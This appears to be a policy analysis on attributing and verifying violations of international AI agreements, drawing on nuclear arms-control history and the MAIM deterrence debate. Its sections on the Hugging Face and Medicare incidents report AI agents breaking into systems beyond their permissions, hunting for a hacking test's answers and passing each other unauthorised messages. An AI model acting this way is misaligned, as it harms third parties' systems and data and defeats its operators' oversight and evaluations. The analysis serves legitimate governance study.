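When a check fails in a declared data centre, inspectors already know the building, its owner and the country. A government that discovers a violation some other way, for example through a cyberattack or a model that nobody admits to having trained, may know none of these. Before it can hold anyone to account, it has to answer four questions:

- Which facility or system carried out the act?
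- Who operated it?
- Which state answers for the operator?
- Did that state order the act or tolerate it?

The answers were obvious for the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile because a government had built each for its own use. Private companies develop most frontier AI, so the answers to the last two questions depend partly on when a state is legally responsible for a company's actions.

### When a state answers for a company

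The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, such as its army and ministries, even when they exceed their orders, but not normally for those of private companies. The main exceptions are when a company exercises governmental powers, when it acts under the state's instructions, direction or control, and when the state later adopts the company's acts as its own.

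It is hard to prove that a government controls a group it supports. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for everything the contras did. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras broke the law. By that standard, a government that subsidises an AI developer and buys its products would not automatically be responsible for the developer's forbidden training run.

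A state also has duties of its own. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. Since Albania controlled the territory where the evidence was, the court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided the evidence left no reasonable doubt. A state could be liable for ignoring a company's violation even if nobody could prove that the state ordered it. But the accuser would have to show that the state knew, and lawyers disagree about how hard a state must look for wrongdoing on its territory.

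Negotiators can write a stricter rule that makes each state responsible for its companies' training runs, whether or not it ordered them. The Outer Space Treaty has a similar clause, which makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and supervise. Under such a rule for AI, who gave the order would matter mainly for how other states responded.

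An agreement would have to define which state is responsible for which activities. Suppose a Chinese developer rents American-owned servers in Malaysia. China, the United States and Malaysia each have some authority over what the developer runs on them. The agreement could hold all three responsible, but Malaysia would have to join, and each government might leave the checking to the others.

### The attack on Hugging Face

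From 11 to 13 July 2026, a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company knew how the agents had got in and which credentials they had accessed, but not which model they ran on, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one whose weights anyone could download.

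The network trail was little help because the agents worked through public services. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that the agents had also got into four accounts on such services and used one as a relay. An investigator tracing the connections back from Hugging Face could have reached an innocent customer's account first.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened inside OpenAI from the company's talk at a security conference. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI began investigating a break-in on its own systems and found Hugging Face credentials among the material its agents had collected. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attackers had used them. OpenAI then realised that the attackers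 were its own agents. Identifying them depended on comparing the victim's records with the operator's.

If the agents had belonged to a Chinese developer that refused to cooperate, American investigators could have demanded records from the services the agents passed through, and might have traced the connections to the developer's network. That would have identified the system and probably the operator, and the developer's location would have pointed to China.

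If the agents had belonged to a Chinese company, tracing the attack to that company would not have shown whether Beijing was behind it. OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability, but investigators would have seen a coordinated break-in that took internal data and credentials, which is also what espionage looks like. OpenAI itself did not know for several days that it was responsible, so a Chinese government that asked its developers and passed on their denials could have been sincere and wrong. Washington would have had no good way to distinguish this from a lie, and could have named the right company while misjudging the government's part in the attack. Bharath Reddy warns in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* (The Indian Express) that a misattributed attack could escalate into a geopolitical crisis.

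Even after OpenAI came forward, outsiders depended on what it chose to share. OpenAI first blamed a combination of models. Five weeks later, its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the attack mainly to one internal research model. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but limited them to the period from 7 to 13 July. According to Willison's timeline, agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May. Treaty inspectors would therefore need the right to choose which dates they examine.

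### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from an Australian agency. The agent then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

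Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI began reviewing billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack and found the breach among them in August. It told the government on 10 September by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent.

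For twelve weeks, Australia did not know there was an attack to attribute, whereas Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it. A developer in a rival state might never have looked for the attack, and would have had little reason to send the email if it had found it. Even OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify a victim, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

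Australia now plans to make such reports compulsory, but it would struggle to enforce the requirement against a foreign developer without help from the developer's government. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September has a similar weakness. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents.

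Both cases are break-ins, so they are better evidence about rules on using AI than about limits on training. An agent can act through computers anywhere, while a large training run needs at least one building full of chips. It is hard to identify who is responsible for a training run mainly when several companies share it.

### A run split among three companies

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies A and B are in one country and company C is in another. A trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sends the weights to B. B trains the model with another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sends it to C, which adds the same amount of training. Each company's training takes about 116 days on 10,000 of the accelerators in the earlier examples. The finished model has been trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although each company has used less than half the permitted amount.

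Whether anyone has broken the agreement depends on what it counts.

| What the limit covers | Who has violated it | What inspectors would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's own training | Nobody | No violation to prove |
| All the training a model has received | C, from halfway through its part | How much training the model had before C received it |
| All the training in a joint project | A, B and C | That the three companies worked together |

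The first rule encourages companies to split their runs. The second holds C responsible for the whole violation, and therefore C's government if states answer for their companies, even though two-thirds of the training took place in the other country. C might also be blameless, because A and B could have lied about how much training the model had already received.

The third rule matches most people's idea of who is responsible, and it would make both states answer for the run. But to prove that the companies shared a plan, inspectors would need contracts, payments or messages, which the companies would hide. This would be the most useful rule if the companies trained at the same time and regularly merged their results, because the total would then pass the limit while all three were working, and no company would have a final step that inspectors could single out.

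The hashes used in recomputation could provide some of the proof. If developers had to submit hashes of a model's weights at the start and end of every training run, inspectors could match C's starting weights to B's final ones without reading either. B could defeat this by changing a few of the weights before sending the file, since the hashes would no longer match. The agreement would therefore have to require C to show where it got any weights it did not train from scratch, and treat a failure to do so as a violation in itself.

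Openly published models make the second rule harder to apply. If a developer published a model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another company used 10²⁵ FLOP to adapt it to its own business, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Every company that adapted the model this heavily would be a violator. Negotiators could exempt published models, but then A could publish its weights for B to download, with no contract or payment for inspectors to find.

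Daley, in War on the Rocks, calls a run distributed across companies or jurisdictions "an accounting and attribution problem". The accounting has to come first, because inspectors can't look for a violator until the agreement specifies whose compute to add together.

### When the maker and the user differ

Identifying the model used in an attack may not identify the attacker, because models can be stolen. If thieves copied an American model and used it to attack a third country, investigators who recognised the model might blame the United States. The developer could produce logs showing that the attack had not gone through its service, but the victim would have to trust the logs. A guilty developer could also claim that somebody had stolen its model.

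That excuse would be fairly plausible. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* also cites a December 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models remain vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that the assessments came from the research organisation RAND, which had no access to its systems, so they are weak evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights.

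With distillation, it may be unclear whether anyone has violated a compute limit. The developer of the copy may have used far less compute than the limit allows, and the developer of the original may have had permission to train it. The best evidence of copying would probably be the original developer's records of many systematic questions from a group of accounts. Investigators would still have to find out who controlled the accounts. China dismissed American accusations of distillation in September, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

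When a developer releases a model or tool openly, anyone can use it. In December 2026 the New York Times reported that American officials suspected hackers linked to China of breaking into several government agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI. The hackers used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* explains that a Chinese engineer had released Artex that summer to help organisations defend themselves, and hackers adapted it. The engineer's nationality is therefore poor evidence of who carried out the attacks. Dakota Cary of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that China's security services are often among the first to use a new hacking tool. This makes them plausible suspects but does not show that they carried out these break-ins. The Chinese embassy denied the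 accusation.

Identifying a suspect did not lead to an obvious penalty either. President Trump responded, "It's life. We spy on China, they spy on us."

### Proving a violation in public

A government may know who broke an agreement and still be unable to prove it, because publishing the evidence could expose the source. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson (2019) call this the disclosure dilemma. The United States faced it over Russia's 9M729 missile and kept the launch sites secret.

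Suppose an engineer at a secret data centre tells a foreign intelligence agency that a forbidden run will finish in six weeks. If only twenty people know that date, a government that publishes it would narrow the accused state's search for the source to those twenty. The government could publish only its conclusion, which the accused state would deny. It could show the evidence to allies in private, which might be enough to get them to join in sanctions. Or it could use the tip to find other evidence that it could publish, perhaps by ordering a commercial satellite image or demanding an inspection. Even then, the inspectors' choice of building might lead the accused state to suspect a leak.

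The dilemma is probably worse for AI than it was for missiles. A photograph of a forbidden silo can show the violation, but one of a data centre shows only that somebody is using a lot of power and cooling. To show that the chips are training a forbidden model, a government may have to reveal that it has a spy inside or access to the developer's network. If the accused state then cuts off that source, the government loses whatever else it was learning from it.

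International inspectors could help states act on intelligence without revealing its source. Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA after it improved its protection of secrets. An AI inspectorate could similarly accept a tip in confidence, send its own team and publish only what the team found. Evidence from agreed monitoring is easier to use, because the accused state already knows about the network taps and the hashes. Inspectors could announce a failed recomputation without exposing a spy.

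Some disputes would still depend on secret intelligence. For sensitive tests of verification methods, Daley suggests a panel trusted by both sides that would protect the methods but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. A similar panel could review accusations if the two governments agreed on its members, but agreement would be hardest just after one had accused the other.

### How few suspects there are

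Attribution would be much easier if only a few organisations could commit the violation. Few organisations have enough chips for a large frontier training run, which Daley describes as a "reasonably visible industrial event". If a forbidden model appeared and only eight organisations had the means to train it, investigators would have eight suspects. Under an agreement that made states answer for their companies, investigators might only need to identify the country. If all eight organisations were in the United States or China, and the US government was confident that no American company had trained the model, it would suspect China.

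This argument is strong when applied to large training runs on a state's own territory. Once a rival has found the data centre, it knows which government to confront, much as the United States knew to confront the Soviet Union over the radar at Krasnoyarsk. Frontier AI can come close to meeting the condition in this case, provided the agreement makes each government responsible for what its companies do.

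Investigators can identify a violator by elimination only if their list of suspects is complete. They could overlook a party that rented chips abroad, took part in a shared training run or used a stolen copy of a model. The list would also grow as training became more efficient, since many universities and ordinary companies could afford a run that needed only a few hundred chips.

The argument is much less useful for rules on how states use AI, because running a finished model takes far fewer resources than training one. Hugging Face could not rule out that its attackers had used a freely downloadable model, so it could not limit its suspects to the few companies able to train a frontier model. One of those companies did turn out to be responsible.

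## Detecting a violation in time, and how much certainty is enough

A government can identify who broke an agreement but find out too late to respond. The deadline depends on the breakout time, which is how long the violator needs to obtain the forbidden capability. For a nuclear programme, analysts usually calculate it as the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that inspectors can use this figure to decide how often to visit.

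### The IAEA's timetable

The IAEA starts from conversion times, its estimates of how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes the state has already built the workshops, practised with substitute materials and finished the rest of the bomb. In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect the sudden removal of one significant quantity.

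| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals determine how often inspectors check each material. They roughly match the conversion times, except for metal, which a state could make into bomb parts about three weeks before the deadline for detecting that it was taken. The IAEA accepts slower detection in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity. When inspectors check a sample, they aim for a 90 percent chance of detecting a theft at the "high" level and only 20 percent at the "low" level. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA kept the same conversion times and said that it cannot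 provide absolute assurance. Governments have relied on this system for decades despite these gaps.

### How long a forbidden training run takes

The equivalent calculation for a training run is:

t = C / (N × s × u)

C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, s is each chip's top speed, and u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40 percent utilisation delivers the 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s used in the earlier examples. Ten thousand of these chips would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days.

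If a run starts just after an inspection, nobody will notice it until the next one, and governments then need time to confirm the finding and respond. The last column of the table allows three weeks for this. That may be optimistic, since the dispute over one unscanned railcar at Votkinsk took most of a month to settle.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Longest safe gap between inspections |
|---|---|---|
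| 10,000 | 289 days | 268 days |
| 50,000 | 58 days | 37 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 8 days |
| 200,000 | 14 days | None |

With 200,000 chips, the run would finish before governments could respond, even if inspectors noticed it on the first day. A violator forced to stop three weeks into a four-week run would still have a model with three-quarters of its training, because developers save copies of the weights as they go.

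Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want chips that block forbidden runs, because a penalty may be useless after a catastrophe. Such a chip could block a run without governments first having to agree, if both sides trusted the chip.

Negotiators could also lengthen the breakout time. The table assumes the violator has already connected its chips and prepared its data and software, much as the IAEA assumes that the workshops exist. A state that first had to build a hidden data centre would need many more months, and its rivals would have more chances to notice. If the agreement allowed no more than 10,000 connected chips at any site, a violator would need most of a year for the run in the table unless it joined several sites.

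All these figures depend on C, and nobody knows how much training a model needs to gain a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a well-defended power grid. The IAEA can use 8 kg of plutonium as a fixed quantity because the physics of a bomb doesn't change, but the training needed for a given AI capability falls as methods improve. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse write that there is no mature science of predicting improvements in AI, and that new capabilities can appear unexpectedly. If a capability took 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁶, 100,000 chips would reach it in about 3 days instead of 29.

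How useful late detection is depends on what the agreement is for. Daley writes in War on the Rocks that finding a training run after its model has been copied "provides information, not a warning". By then, an agreement meant to keep a dangerous model from existing has failed. If the aim was to avoid surprise, the rival can still strengthen its networks against the new model. Late detection does the least harm under a cap on the number of chips, because inspectors can still remove the extra ones.

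### Three inspections or seven

Governments also have to decide how likely detection must be. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union argued about this from 1958 to 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors.

Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year were enough under a test ban and that more would amount to spying, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the United States asked for 20 in 1960 and had come down to seven by February 1963. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer of three in late 1961. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev dropped his opposition to inspections in a December 1962 letter to Kennedy but would allow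 only two or three.

Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had discussed the number of inspections informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets understood him to have said two to four, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his own offer again, and the three governments banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

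*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports an American estimate that 10 to 15 sizeable tremors a year in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified. Suppose there were 12 such earthquakes and one secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test. Three inspections would catch it 23 percent of the time, and seven would catch it 54 percent of the time. With three secret tests, three inspections would catch at least one 52 percent of the time, and seven would do so 88 percent of the time. Better seismology could improve these odds, but the Senate would still have to judge whether they were good enough.

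The argument became harder to settle in 1959, when Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation proposed hiding tests through cavity decoupling. He calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, because the surrounding rock would absorb much less of the shock. An official panel estimated a factor of about ten that year, and experiments in 1960 supported the principle but suggested a factor below 300. As late as 1963, Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the factor could be 200.

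Digging the cavity was also difficult. One American project planned to spend a year and $3.2 million on a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not begun construction, even though the work did not have to be secret.

Richards and Zavales find that American officials often underestimated their ability to monitor a ban. Romney testified in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero, partly because seismologists had learned to compare different kinds of seismic waves. By the late 1960s they could already monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. The officials could not have known how good monitoring would become, since very few underground tests had taken place when the talks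 began. But the treaty's exemption for underground tests long outlasted the technical doubts, and states carried out more than 1,500 such tests over the next three decades.

### Who decides what is adequate

Richards and Zavales complain that governments asked scientists whether monitoring was acceptable, which was a political question. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher focused her research on this issue. Drawing on her work, Daley argues that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable opinions, and politicians choose within that range.

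Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, finds that governments agree on verification when the main players at home and abroad want the treaty and consider the burdens of checking tolerable. Opponents of a treaty use the real difficulties of verification to block it. Her history ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a complete test ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily, so by then better seismometers would not have produced a treaty.

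The American standard of "effective" verification requires detecting militarily significant violations in time, which leaves plenty of room for such politics. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* says that Secretary of State James Baker extended the standard to "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. A training run 5 percent over a limit could therefore count as trivial or as the start of a pattern. The public may be unable to judge such claims. *Politics of verification* describes how both supporters and opponents of arms control with the Soviet Union exaggerated, while nearly all the relevant evidence was secret.

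If governments set their standards by the danger alone, the most dangerous weapons would have the strictest verification. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, published by Uppsala University, tested this on 31 arms control agreements. They scored each from 0 to 100 on six features, such as how deeply inspectors could look and whether inspections were automatic. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions:

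| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain the exceptions better than danger does. This is plausible, but their study came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026, and they chose the features and weights themselves. The scores also measure what a treaty provides for rather than how well its verification worked. New START, for example, scores highly even though inspections stopped for more than a third of its life.

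Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting requirements for AI more readily than deep access to models and data. But their results could support a more ambitious forecast, because the three highest-scoring treaties were each between two rivals, and each rival could demand as much as the other. An agreement between the United States and China might be similar.

### When doubt leads to demands for more access

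Daley argues that in AI these problems can make one another worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, so its rival becomes less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and makes the inspected state more afraid of espionage. Daley thinks advances in AI would speed up this cycle, because software that can find a forbidden run in monitoring data can also find other secrets there.

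There is good historical evidence that fear of espionage leads states to restrict inspections. Khrushchev refused them, and Saddam Hussein blocked inspectors from his palaces. With AI, the inspected state would also have to worry about data it had already handed over. Records of when chips were available might reveal how reliable its computing system is, and a future model might extract more from them than today's analysts can.

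Restricted access creates less doubt when the rival can learn more by itself. Without inspections, the United States could not rule out that Russia had slightly exceeded the limit on warheads. But its knowledge of Soviet nuclear tests improved after 1963 without any inspectors, because seismology improved. Governments do not yet have an equivalent way to tell from outside what a data centre's chips are computing.

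The test-ban talks only partly support the claim that doubt leads to ever greater demands. Opponents used cavity decoupling to argue that no ban could be verified, but over the same period the United States reduced its demand from 20 inspections to seven. When the two sides still could not agree, they settled for a narrower treaty that needed no inspections. Governments can therefore escape Daley's cycle by agreeing to limit less, though in this case underground testing continued as a result.

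Nobody has yet tested the claim that AI would speed up the cycle. Better analysis could also slow the cycle down if it helped governments find hidden data centres from satellite images and trade records, because they could then ask for less access.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed. Engineers would also test how much a rival could learn by asking many questions and combining the answers with other intelligence. Daley cites research that reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he calls the idea that this approach could work against a state conjecture. Filterability also would not restrict what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

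He also wants both sides to agree in advance on how to test claims that a violator could evade detection. The tests would be independently replicated, with their funding disclosed and margins of error stated. Such rules would have prevented a dispute in the talks of 1959, when Soviet delegates refused to consider new American test data because the seismometers differed from those that experts had specified the year before. A joint working group then failed to reach a common conclusion, and each of the three delegations attached its own views to the report. The rules probably would not have removed the suspicion behind the dispute.

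### Testing together before there is a treaty

Scientists later made more progress when governments were not trying to conclude a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts met for twenty years from 1976 (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*). A report to the Conference on Disarmament lists American, Soviet and Chinese experts among those who contributed national research. In 1987 the group agreed to hold its second large experiment, in which countries would exchange and analyse seismic recordings. Its third began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995 (Ringdal 1996), and negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the following year. The treaty's monitoring system uses concepts that the group developed and tested.

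*Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) credits the group with helping to keep the idea of a complete nuclear test ban alive when few governments wanted one. Ola Dahlman, one of its chairmen, concluded that scientists can do the technical groundwork before political negotiations start. The group's work made a ban easier to verify, but the test ban treaty has still not entered into force, and both the United States and China have signed it without ratifying it.

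Daley says an AI counterpart could not take decades and would need short cycles of testing, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises. For example, Chinese engineers could hide a training run among a data centre's ordinary work while American engineers tried to find it, then swap roles. The results would show how quickly each method worked and what else the searchers had learned. The two countries could do this before agreeing on any limit.

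### What to do about a violation

Even prompt detection won't deter a violator that expects no serious consequences. The strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, examined this problem in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) and in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" The consequences he considered were world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and punishment beyond that.

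Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains why Iklé thought restoration alone would deter poorly. A violator gains if it isn't caught, and if it is, it may end up no worse off than without the agreement. Iklé summed this up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He therefore wanted violators to expect a lasting military disadvantage. For that threat to be believable, the injured state had to be willing to spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race. He expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly.

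With AI, restoration would usually mean training a similar model. Suppose a rival discovers a forbidden model 30 days after its completion, takes two weeks to decide how to respond, and trains its own in 29 days. It would finish 73 days after the violator. That delay might be acceptable if the agreement was meant to preserve a military balance. But if the two states had banned such models because they considered them dangerous in themselves, restoration would add a second one. The injured state might reasonably decide not to train it, and the violator could count on that decision.

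It is also uncertain whether other countries would punish a violation. Roberts notes that since 1961 governments have created many bodies to handle violations, and that an American negotiator credited sanctions with influencing North Korea in the 1990s. But he finds that states rarely act against violations that do not threaten them. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) expected smaller powers to hesitate before imposing sanctions or using force against a great power that broke a ban on nuclear weapons. The United States and China are also permanent members of the UN Security Council, so either could veto action against itself.

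Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and how they will respond. The response could begin with closer inspection and escalate to suspending access to each other's markets. This would let governments treat a minor discrepancy differently from a secret training run. But trade sanctions often take months to have much effect, and a training run on 100,000 chips takes only 29 days.

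The first response would therefore have to be almost automatic. Negotiators disagreed about this in 1958, when Western delegates wanted every suspicious, unidentified tremor to lead to an inspection and Soviet delegates wanted a veto. An AI agreement could require the owner to stop any suspect chips until inspectors had checked a sample of their records. The owner would lose some computing time if the alarm was false, and a real violator would make no further progress on those chips. This could work at a declared data centre, where inspectors can confirm that the chips have stopped. If the accused government denies that the data centre exists, its rival would have to fall back on sanctions, a training run of its own, or force.

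## Deterrence by threatened sabotage instead of a treaty

A government that discovers a secret training run abroad, and receives only denials, may have to choose between accepting it and using force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to threaten force much earlier, even without a treaty. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it alone might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, by anything from covert interference with a training run to physical attacks on data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to build superintelligence alone.

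They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney separates the proposal's prediction that great powers will behave like this anyway from its advice on making the standoff more stable, for example by telling rivals what would provoke sabotage and by leaving AI projects open to attack.

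### Acting before the capability exists

Under MAD, each side keeps weapons that would survive an attack, for instance on submarines, so it can wait until an attack has happened and still retaliate. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival has the capability, because afterwards it may be too weak to respond. The argument depends on five premises, which differ from their nuclear counterparts.

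| What MAIM requires | Counterpart in nuclear deterrence |
|---|---|
| 1. Other states can see a rival's bid for superintelligence. | Satellites and radar can detect incoming missiles. |
| 2. They can recognise the point at which they must act. | A nuclear attack is a distinct event. |
| 3. Sabotage works and sets the project back far enough. | Enough weapons survive a first strike to devastate the attacker. |
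| 4. The rival believes they would carry out the threat. | A country that has suffered a nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating. |
| 5. Escalation stays limited. | The threat is destruction on a vast scale, so it doesn't rely on keeping a conflict small. |

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, objects that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. He attributes the nuclear peace to each side's ability to retaliate, not to a constant threat of preemption. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the parallel with MAD was meant only to help explain the idea, and compare MAIM instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM has to work only for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

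This is a fair reply, but it means that MAD's record can't be used as evidence that MAIM would work. The Iranian comparison isn't reassuring either, because Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

### Seeing the bid

Hendrycks and Khoja think a bid would be hard to hide because it would need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and because most AI developers have lax security. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reply that developers may learn to spread training across concealed sites. Even when a project is visible, outsiders may not be able to tell how dangerous its models are, because inputs and test scores are poor indicators of military capability.

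*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two mistakes a government could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence, because real bids would be rare. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in any year that a rival is making a bid, and that intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of real bids but also wrongly report a bid in 10 percent of the years without one. Only about 16 percent of their warnings would be correct, so a government that acted on every warning would usually attack a harmless project.

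False alarms threatened nuclear deterrence too, but a leader with submarines at sea could wait for confirmation. Under MAIM, a government that waits may lose its chance to sabotage a rival's project. Arnold describes how this pressure could reinforce itself, with each side expecting to be attacked if it appears close to superintelligence and so wanting to attack first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

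Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but argue that it would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would have reasons to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. So whether MAIM reduces the danger depends on how well governments can tell each other what they would attack.

### Recognising when to act

Hendrycks has suggested a specific red line, which he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. According to David Abecassis's essay *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025), Hendrycks expects a recursion to last for months and to be noticeable from outside.

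Abecassis doubts this line would work, because AI's contribution to research grows gradually. A developer might let AI systems do 30 percent of its research one year, 50 percent the next and 80 percent the year after, and no single step would seem to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". Abecassis adds that waiting for full automation could be too late, because a recursion might reach superintelligence before anyone could respond.

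Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Nobody has seen a recursion, so both sides rely on forecasts.

They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

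The comparison supports the general point about ambiguity, but less strongly for AI. Anyone who attacks a power grid knows they are doing so, and may have several reasons to hold back. A company that automates more of its research may be trying to beat its competitors, and may not know that a foreign government regards the next step as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks between governments to clear up these misunderstandings. The governments would also have to pass the warnings on to their companies and make sure the companies heeded them.

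Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could observe either more easily than a change in how researchers work. But companies also need these facilities for ordinary products, and Abecassis accepts that the earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits. Using force to defend it would therefore be harder to justify.

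### Whether sabotage would set a project back

Abecassis thinks that most sabotage would only delay a project. If somebody corrupts a training run, developers can return to a saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have. In exercises where players acted as the US and Chinese governments, the two sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept making progress, though more slowly. Abecassis had not seen any attack, even a physical one, stop AI development in an exercise. He calls this a limited sample, and such exercises are better evidence of what the players expect than of what an attack would do.

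Mazarr doubts either country could carry out a large enough attack. He writes that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think an attack is easier because chips are concentrated in a few huge data centres, and that protecting those data centres would take time and money away from research.

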